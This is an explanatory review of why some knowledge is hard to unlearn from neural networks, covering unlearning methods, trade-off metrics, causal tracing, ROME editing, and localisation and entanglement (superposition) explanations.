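# Localisation and entanglement as explanations of why some knowledge is hard to unlearn from neural networks

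## What makes knowledge hard to unlearn, and how is the difficulty measured?

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained neural network, ideally without harming its other abilities. One reason to do this is privacy law, which in the European Union and California gives people a right to request deletion of their data. Other reasons are that language models sometimes recite copyrighted books, and that a model which helps biologists with experiments may also help someone build a weapon. The most obvious approach is to retrain from scratch without the offending data, but for a large language model this is far too expensive to do at every request. Researchers therefore adjust the trained model's parameters (the numerical weights set by training) for a comparatively small number of further steps, hoping to get a model close to the one retraining would have produced.

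Unlearning works much better for some knowledge than for other knowledge. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, offers two explanations. Testing either one requires specifying what "hard" means, because the literature uses the word for several different things.

### The unlearning problem

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, state the problem in a form used by much of the field. A training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, run on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, produces the original model $\theta^o$. The forget set $\mathcal{S}$ is the part of the data whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}$ is the rest. An unlearning algorithm takes the original model and both sets and returns an unlearned model $\theta^u$. The reference point is the retrained model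 $\theta^r = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{R})$, which is trained without the forget set.

Training depends on random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so neither retraining nor unlearning yields one fixed model. The formal definition of unlearning therefore compares the distributions of models that the two procedures produce. An algorithm is an $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearner if, for every set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus $\delta$, and the same holds with the two procedures swapped. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. For the fast methods used on neural networks, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are generally unknown, so researchers compare the models' behaviour instead.

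Matching the retrained model is different from erasing the knowledge entirely. A network that never saw one particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise the cat because it has seen thousands of others, so correctly unlearning that photograph should leave the answer unchanged. Work on language models often aims to remove more. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes influence removal, which aims to match the retrained model's behaviour, from full removal, which aims to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, and pursues the latter. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) similarly aims to move a model's answers to forget-set questions as far as possible from the undesired ones, even when the questions are rephrased, while leaving answers to other questions unchanged. This stronger aim is understandable for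 hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't specify when to stop unlearning, and the stopping point affects nearly every measurement of difficulty.

If the forget set covers a whole subject, such as biology, some of the knowledge the model should keep, such as medicine, is very closely related to what it should forget. This adjacent knowledge is usually the first place to look for damage, because many unlearning runs do nothing to protect it.

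### The methods

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{S}}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{R}}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big].$$

The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight on retention. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

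Gradient ascent is the simplest choice. It minimises $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the training loss with its sign reversed, so that each step makes the forget set less probable. This quantity has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish. Wang and colleagues trace the excessive unlearning to the gradient. For a single token (a word or piece of a word) with probability $p$, $\nabla \log p = \tfrac{1}{p}\nabla p$. The multiplier $\tfrac{1}{p}$ is 2 for a token at probability 0.5 and 1,000 for one already pushed down to 0.001, so it is largest for the tokens that least need further unlearning.

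Adding the retain loss to gradient ascent gives gradient difference, which is essentially the method called NegGrad+ in the image-classification literature. According to the review of methods in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), the retain term helps, but the ascent term tends to dominate the updates and overall performance still suffers.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), introduced by Wang and colleagues, multiplies each token's log-probability by $p^{\alpha}$. If that weight is held constant when taking the gradient, the multiplier $1/p$ becomes $p^{\alpha-1}$. The bias towards already forgotten tokens disappears at $\alpha = 1$, and smaller positive values only reduce it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) combines WGA with a retain term and sets $\alpha = 0.1$, which corrects the bias only mildly. For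 the token with probability 0.001, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 500.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from a technique for training models on human preferences. It keeps only the "dispreferred" half of that technique and puts the forget set there. Let $r$ be the ratio of the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set response to the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss for that response is

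$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta}),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent times a weight, $2r^\beta / (1 + r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as forgetting proceeds. With $\beta = 1$, an example that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.18. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple logistic-regression setting, that the parameters drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and only with its logarithm under NPO. As $\beta$ goes to zero the two methods coincide.

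SimNPO replaces NPO's ratio between the current and original models' probabilities with the response's own probability, corrected for length. The term inside the bracket becomes $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Fan and colleagues, who proposed SimNPO, argue that distance from the original model is a poor guide to how much more unlearning an example needs. All NPO weights start near 1, so the early steps behave much like gradient ascent, and much of the damage happens during those steps.

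Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer, rather than its output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to unlearn hazardous knowledge. At one chosen layer, training pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a fixed vector $c\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction and $c$ a scale (notation from *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). On retain-set text, it holds the activations at their original values. Wybitul and colleagues use a version that changes only the MLP (feed-forward) weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

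Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) has the oddest loss of the group. It comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, and Wybitul and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDR}} = \text{CE}(\theta; \text{retain}) - \lambda \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|\theta|}\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2},$$

where CE is the mean training loss per token, $|\theta|$ the number of parameters and $\theta_0$ the original weights. The forget set appears nowhere in it. The optimiser has to keep the retain loss low while moving the weights as far as it can from where they began, and knowledge that the retain data does not hold in place gets lost on the way.

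### What "hard" can mean

In one sense, knowledge is hard to unlearn when removing it damages other knowledge that the model should keep. This damage is measured as the rise in loss, or the fall in accuracy, on the retained knowledge at a stated level of forgetting. The level must be stated because almost any method does little damage if it also removes little knowledge.

Knowledge can also be hard to unlearn because what a model seems to have lost can return with further training, even on data that doesn't contain the forgotten material. The literature calls this relearning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues unlearned individual examples from image classifiers until accuracy on the forget set was around 50%, then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retain set alone. Forget-set accuracy rose to nearly 100%. It stayed at 50% for a control model retrained from scratch without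 the forget set, which suggests that the recovery came from information about the forgotten examples that had survived in the weights, rather than from general improvement at the task.

Knowledge can also be hard to unlearn in the sense that one procedure removes some facts in the forget set and leaves others. Fan and colleagues found this on TOFU, a benchmark of question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They split the forget set by answer length and scored how closely the NPO model resembled a retrained one on each half. On a scale where 1 is best, the half with longer answers scored 0.81 and the half with shorter answers 0.58. The score was near zero for answers that the original model had memorised strongly. Part of this unevenness comes from a flaw in NPO that SimNPO reduces. But Boglioni and colleagues found that two rather different methods left largely the same personal profiles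 recoverable in their larger model, which hints that some facts are inherently hard to remove. They give this result little weight because few profiles resurfaced under those methods.

An explanation of one of these difficulties may not explain the others. At 50% accuracy on the forget set, Siddiqui's classifiers looked just like the retrained model, and only later fine-tuning revealed a difference. Low damage to retained knowledge is therefore no evidence that the targeted knowledge has been permanently removed. A property of the whole forget set, such as its resemblance to the retain set, might explain the average damage but not why one author's biography is harder to remove than another's in the same set. A fact may also be hard to remove because the model saw it very often, even if removing it does no unusual damage to retained knowledge.

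### Comparing whole curves

Published comparisons often give each method one row in a table. A typical example is the table of TOFU results from Fan and colleagues, for a language model with seven billion parameters and a forget set of 5% of the authors.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 |
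| Gradient difference | 0.000000004 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Forget quality here is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how the unlearned and retrained models behave on the forget set, so a high value means the test did not detect a difference. Model utility summarises performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

Each row records one stopping point under one choice of settings. The runs of Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the same two quantities throughout unlearning, show how much the stopping point matters. When they removed 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step, where the model was close to the retrained one, and then deteriorated drastically. The same method would have looked tolerable if stopped at step six and useless if stopped later. Zhang and colleagues add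 that the best stopping point varies from case to case with no visible pattern.

Single points also can't be compared when they differ on both axes. Suppose one run raises the forget loss by 0.2 and the retain loss by 0.01, while another raises them by 0.6 and 0.04. The second run has done three times the forgetting and four times the damage. Which run is better depends on how much the first would have raised the retain loss had it continued until the forget loss had risen by 0.6, which the two points don't show.

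The remedy is to trace the retain–forget trade-off, the curve showing the least damage to the knowledge the model should keep at each level of forgetting. One runs the method many times with different learning rates and loss weights, plots every run, and keeps those that no other run beats on both forgetting and damage. These runs form a Pareto frontier. One can then compare two frontiers by reading off the damage on each at the same level of forgetting.

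Wybitul and colleagues do this for language models that have biology as the forget set. They run four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and measure both losses as changes from each model's own starting values, because some of the models start out better than others. They make their comparisons at the point where the forget loss has risen by 0.4. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the model assigns to a typical biology token has then fallen by about a third ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$). They also end a run once the forget loss exceeds that of a model trained without any biology by more than a small margin, because they think any further rise reflects general damage to the model rather than the removal of biology.

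A frontier traced from only a handful of settings is an upper bound, since a better, untried setting could lie below it. Ratios of retain loss also need to be reported with the absolute values. In the experiments of Wybitul and colleagues, retain losses were about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under WDR, so one model's loss under RMU can be several times another's while both are still tiny. The meaningful comparison is between models under the same method.

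### The tug-of-war score

Zhao and colleagues compress the trade-off into a single number instead. Their tug-of-war score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one on three bodies of data, the forget set, the retain set and a test set that neither model saw in training. Writing $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies on a given set, the score is

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})\,(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})\,(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}).$$

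The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one on all three accuracies. If the two models differ by 0.10 on the forget set, 0.02 on the retain set and 0.03 on the test set, the score is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.856. Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with 3,000 images to forget. They report 0.849 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set, 0.802 for NegGrad+ and 0.731 for SalUn, a method that trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set.

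Because the score is a product, a large gap on any one component lowers it, so a method cannot score well by forgetting everything or by doing nothing. But the score does not show which gap lowered it. In the example, the forget set is off by 0.10 and the retain set by 0.02. A second model with these two gaps swapped would also score 0.856, although the first has mostly failed to match retraining on what it should forget and the second has mostly damaged what it should keep. A low score therefore does not by itself establish a high retain cost.

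Because the score uses absolute gaps, forgetting too much also lowers it. If the retrained model still classifies 90% of the forget images correctly and the unlearned model none, the score can be at most 0.10. This penalty is appropriate when the goal is influence removal, but not when it is full removal. The score also doesn't measure relearning. Siddiqui's classifiers match the retrained model's 50% accuracy on the forget set, so their forget-set gap would be close to zero and would barely lower their score. Computing the score also requires a retrained model, which is practical for small image classifiers but seldom for large language models.

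Interpretability research has produced two explanations of why some knowledge is harder to unlearn. According to localisation, the difficulty depends on where in the network's parameters the knowledge is stored. According to entanglement, it depends on how much of the network's internal structure that knowledge shares with the knowledge to be kept.

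## What does the localisation explanation say?

According to the localisation explanation, a network stores each piece of knowledge in a limited set of weights, and unlearning goes wrong when it changes other weights instead. For example, unlearning can make an author's biography less probable by changing the weights that store it, or by changing weights that the model also uses for grammar or for other authors. A forget loss alone does not favour the first kind of change over the second.

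This leads to predictions about all three kinds of difficulty. If someone could find the weights that hold a fact, updating only those weights should do less damage, because everything stored elsewhere would stay as it was. The removal should also last, since no remnant of the fact would be left for further training to build on. Some facts would be harder to remove than others because the network spreads them across more weights. A fact stored in a few weights should be easy to remove, but an update small enough to spare the rest of the network would leave much of a widely spread fact behind. Unlearning should therefore fail if it changes the wrong weights or if no small set of weights holds the fact.

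The prediction about damage needs the extra premise that the weights storing the fact store little else. If a fact were stored in a hundred known weights that also stored a hundred other facts, updating only those weights would protect the rest of the network but not the other facts.

### The MLP layer as a memory

The localisation explanation draws heavily on an interpretation of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token's vector separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out that the MLP parts contain about two-thirds of the parameters, and propose that these parts work as a memory.

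Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector that enters an MLP. Leaving out constant terms, the output is

$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}K^{\top})\,V = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i).$$

Each hidden unit $i$ has a key $\mathbf{k}_i$, which is a row of the first weight matrix, and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, which is a row of the second. The layer takes the dot product of the input with each key, then applies a function $f$, typically one that turns negative numbers into zero, to get a memory coefficient $m_i$. It multiplies each value vector by its coefficient and adds up the results. If a layer had three hidden units with coefficients 0.2, 0 and 1.5, its output would be $0.2\mathbf{v}_1 + 1.5\mathbf{v}_3$.

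To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the 25 text fragments that produced the largest coefficients for each key. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

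The evidence on value vectors is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's strongest example. The two words almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers they matched in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%.

The key-value reading gives localisation a natural unit, the value vector, since a fact might be stored in one or a few of them. But the same experiments count against the simplest version of this idea, because most outputs combined many value vectors. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's hidden units, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value vector in it. The exceptions often involved very common words or very short inputs. Researchers still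 use the framework. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares key-value memories with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are trained separately to decompose a model's activations.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out which internal states matter when a model recalls a particular fact. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. In a procedure called causal tracing, they ran the model three times on a prompt that stops just before the object.

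1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers save the hidden state (the model's internal vector) for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens at the input. The model no longer has a clear signal of what the sentence is about and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

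If restoring a state brings the right answer back, that state carried information the model needed. The measure is the indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o],$$

where $o$ is the correct object, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}$ its probability once the state $h$ is back in place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001 under noise. A state that brought it back to 0.4 would have an indirect effect of 0.399.

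Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Measured separately at this position, the MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contributions at 1.6. When the researchers restored a hidden state but held the MLPs at their corrupted values, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, which indicates that they had worked through the MLPs above them.

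Based on this, the researchers proposed that when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of that subject, and attention in later layers copies the result to the position where the model produces the answer. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well. If so, finding the layer that happens to hold a fact may be less useful for localised unlearning than it sounds.

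### Editing a fact in one layer

Causal tracing concerns activations, but unlearning changes weights, so Meng and colleagues connected the two by building an editor called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which replaces one fact by changing one matrix. They treat the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a store that maps keys to values. A key is the whole vector of hidden-unit activations that the subject produces, whereas Geva and colleagues treat a single unit as a key.

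The edit needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ for the new fact. The key is the average activation vector at the subject's last token, taken over 50 random pieces of preceding text. An optimiser finds the value by searching for an MLP output that leads the model to predict the new object while leaving its general description of the subject alone. ROME then makes the smallest disturbance to the other stored pairs that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$:

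$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse keeps the change small along directions where those keys have large components.

ROME edits only one layer but generally changes every value vector in it. The columns of $W$ are the value vectors of the layer's hidden units, and the formula adds a multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$ to each of them. The multiple for unit $i$ is the $i$-th entry of $C^{-1}k_*$, which is rarely exactly zero. ROME's success is therefore evidence that one layer can hold a fact, but much weaker evidence that a handful of value vectors do.

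Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for a model to adopt, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. It also contains rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects, for which the model's answers should not change. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the original. The last column instead gives the percentage of facts about similar subjects that it still got right.

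| Model | New answer | New answer, rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The fine-tuning baseline also changed only a single layer, so ROME's advantage in the last column must come largely from the form of its update rather than from locality. Better support for localisation comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers applied ROME at each combination of layer and token. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they were made at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects.

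The edits worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needed its own edit. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of a subject may therefore have to find it in several places.

### How localised unlearning chooses weights

Localised unlearning applies the same reasoning to removing facts rather than replacing them. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain that these methods commonly score parts of the network by their relevance to the forget set, then apply an ordinary unlearning loss to the highest-scoring parts and freeze the rest. The developers of these methods argue that unrestricted updates make the model forget general knowledge, and that updating a critical subset of weights is enough for unlearning.

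MemFlex and WAGLE, both from 2024, differ in how finely they divide the network. MemFlex selects LoRA modules, which are small trainable matrices that developers attach to a model's weight matrices, so it cannot separate two facts that share a module. WAGLE selects individual weights, which allows any pattern of selection, but there are billions of weights, so it must rank a great many small contributions correctly. To compare the two methods on equal terms, Lee and colleagues converted both to score value vectors, though they acknowledge that the converted versions may not reflect the original designs.

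The scores can be very simple. One method, which Lee and colleagues call Activations, scores each value vector by the size of its memory coefficient. A value vector counts as relevant if its hidden unit is strongly active while the model produces forget-set text. A unit that is strongly active on almost any text would also score highly.

Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, use a more elaborate score. They take a hidden unit's activation $\beta$ on a forget-set example and scale it up from near zero to its full value in $m$ equal steps. At each step they compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that activation. The unit's score on the example is

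$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=j\beta/m}.$$

This sum approximates the difference in loss between having the unit fully on and fully off. The method adds up each unit's scores over the forget set and selects every unit whose total exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest total in its layer. Unlearning then updates only those units and the attention layers.

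Agarwal and colleagues compared this restricted unlearning with the same procedure without the restriction. They report that the restriction improved model utility by 5–6% for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1–2% for a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. They attribute Llama's larger gain to its forget-set signal being concentrated in fewer units, as the localisation explanation predicts.

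With only two models, which also differ in size and architecture, that attribution is a guess. The comparison also relies on single stopping points. On TOFU, the Llama model answered 78% of retain-set questions exactly right with the restriction and 72% without it, but it also still answered 20% of forget-set questions correctly rather than 10%, so it retained more partly because it had forgotten less. With the restriction, the OLMo model forgot more and retained slightly less. On a second benchmark, LUME, overall scores for both forgetting and retention improved for both models. Even so, a comparison with unrestricted updating can't separate the benefit of choosing the right units from the benefit of changing fewer units. That would take a control with the same number of units chosen at random.

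### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

The first serious challenge to the approach came from research on model editing. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had used averages over many facts. If localisation shows where to edit, then edits to a fact that tracing locates in layer 17 should work best at or near that layer.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already knew. Causal tracing located many of these facts well outside layers 4 to 9, where the standard editors make their changes. For each fact, the study applied ROME separately at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the greatest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between this score and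 the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

They then fitted regressions to predict edit success. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%, so knowing where tracing located the fact added only about 0.1 percentage points.

This figure makes tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the one layer where edits often fail, which leaves little for any other variable to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the task. The layer alone then explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

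One of those versions, fact erasure, is close to unlearning. The edit lowers the probability of the true answer, for example "Spain" as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, instead of inserting a false one. Tracing results were hardly more useful here. Editing five adjacent layers, to match the range of layers that tracing restored, did not help either. Tracing results contributed most when the edit forced the model to give the true answer to a prompt with a noised subject. This task copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use.

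Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this account, causal tracing can correctly locate a fact without reliably showing where to intervene.

The result supports only narrow conclusions about unlearning. The experiments covered whole MLP layers and simple factual prompts, in models of up to six billion parameters. They also measured only the model's answers immediately after an edit. An edit that overrides a fact from another layer would presumably leave the original in place, where later training could bring it back. Hase and colleagues give good reason to doubt that tracing finds the best layer for changing an answer, but their experiments do not test whether editing the weights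 that hold a fact makes its removal last.

### Neurons shared between sequences

Causal tracing is only one localisation method, and it might be a poor one. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) presents two benchmarks for evaluating such methods directly, using passages that models had memorised word for word.

In the first benchmark, called INJ, Chang and colleagues chose a small share of the neurons in each layer and fine-tuned only the corresponding weights until the model had learned a new passage. They then checked whether a localisation method could find those neurons. The test covers four models, from GPT-2 to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The second benchmark, DEL, uses passages that a model memorised during its original training. Nobody knows which neurons hold these passages, so they switch off the neurons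 a method has found and check whether the model can still recite the passage, and whether it can still recite others.

The methods found neurons that contributed to memorisation, but removing them often affected the recitation of other passages too, according to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025). Boglioni and colleagues likewise interpret the study as showing that memorised passages largely share the neurons that attribution methods identify.

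This bears on the extra premise behind the damage prediction. If the weights that matter for one passage also matter for many others, confining unlearning to them concentrates the damage instead of preventing it. On a less pessimistic reading, each passage has its own storage, and the methods are picking up neurons that help recite any memorised text. DEL results can't show which reading is right because, as Chang and colleagues note, DEL has no ground truth.

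### Value vectors that unlearning leaves alone

A third line of work examines how ordinary unlearning affects the places where knowledge is supposedly stored. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied value vectors that carry recognisable concepts and found that unlearning by fine-tuning leaves them almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result from another 2024 paper with Yihuai Hong as first author, which found that current methods change how a model retrieves knowledge but not the value vectors themselves.

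The key-value formula shows how this can happen. A value vector contributes $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the layer's output, so the model stops expressing that vector's content if $\mathbf{v}_i$ changes or if $m_i$ falls to zero. The coefficient $m_i$ depends on the key and on the incoming vector $\mathbf{x}$, which every earlier layer helps to produce. Small changes in many places can therefore reduce $m_i$ to zero while leaving $\mathbf{v}_i$ intact. If later training happened to raise $m_i$ again, the model could once more express the supposedly removed knowledge.

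This is the early result most favourable to localisation. It suggests that existing methods fail because they change the wrong weights, and that a method aimed at the value vectors might do better. The argument depends on having identified the right vectors. If the concept is stored elsewhere, unchanged value vectors are not evidence that unlearning has failed.

### The circularity problem

In all of this work on naturally learned facts, researchers cannot judge whether a localisation method has found the right weights, because nobody knows which weights are right for a fact that a model picked up in ordinary training. They could take the weights chosen by one attribution method as the truth and score other methods against them, but Boglioni and colleagues point out that this is circular. A high score would show that two methods agree, but both might be wrong in the same way, for instance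 by favouring neurons that are active on all kinds of text.

Many studies have tried to address this by changing the suggested weights and checking that the model's behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues note that such a check does not show that the edit works better where the localisation signal is stronger, that those weights are necessary, or that they are the best place to intervene. ROME works at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so an edit would probably have succeeded at whichever layer tracing suggested.

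Researchers can know where knowledge is stored by choosing which weights will hold it before the model learns it. Chang and colleagues did this in the INJ benchmark to evaluate localisation methods, and later researchers have done it to test unlearning.

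## What does the entanglement explanation say?

Unlearning can damage knowledge a network should keep, even when it changes exactly the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, because the network may use the same weights for both. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement as the degree to which the forget and retain domains share structure (representations, processing pathways or parameters) in a network. According to the entanglement explanation, the more structure the two domains share, the more removing one damages the other.

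Suppose a model uses the same internal feature, one for proteins on a cell's surface, to answer questions about how a virus enters a cell and how a vaccine works. Unlearning that makes this feature useless for the virus question also makes it useless for the vaccine question. A model with a separate feature for each could lose its knowledge of virology with little damage to its knowledge of vaccines.

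The entanglement explanation predicts that a more entangled model should have a worse retain–forget trade-off, losing more of the knowledge it is meant to keep at any given level of forgetting. Adjacent knowledge should be damaged most because it probably shares most with the forget set.

The explanation says less about the other kinds of difficulty. Removing a fact with many close neighbours among the retained facts should damage retained knowledge more than removing an isolated one, but it doesn't follow that unlearning will fail to remove the fact. Entanglement might also help forgotten knowledge return if training on retained data rebuilds features that the forgotten knowledge had used, provided the rest of that knowledge survived unlearning.

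### Why networks share structure

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, and interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. An update that changes this neuron to remove one of these responses may also affect the others.

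Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature, roughly a property of the input that a network represents, as a direction in the space of the network's activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can often lower its loss by representing many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving features directions that are not all perpendicular. These features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look partly active. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs, because sparse features are seldom active together.

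With three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best way to store all three is an equilateral triangle:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The toy network adds up the directions of the active features. To recover a feature, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's own direction and turns negative results into zero (this description omits a constant term). If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the sum is $(1, 0)$ and the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The negative values become zero, so the recovery is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the sum is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers both at half strength.

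Suppose someone removes feature 1 by deleting its direction, which means setting the first coordinate of every activation to zero. The activation for feature 2 becomes $(0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and its dot product with $w_2$ falls from 1 to ¾. Feature 3 loses a quarter of its strength in the same way. In three dimensions, with a perpendicular direction for each feature, the deletion would have left the other two features unchanged.

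Even with superposition, this damage can sometimes be avoided. Each feature in the toy network has its own input weights, so one could set feature 1's weights to zero and leave the others unchanged. In a real network, the features do not arrive separately at the input, and an unlearning method that can't isolate them may have to alter the space they share.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see when superposition appears. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions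 forming a pentagon.

The toy networks kept features that occur together perpendicular where there was room, and put features that never occur together in opposite directions. Text about biology often mentions medicine, an adjacent subject, so a shortage of dimensions alone should lead a network to keep the two apart and to overlap biology with something unrelated. If biology and medicine do overlap, a more likely reason is that both need some of the same features, such as one for infection. A severe shortage could have a similar effect, since the toy networks merged features that occur together when they had too little room for both.

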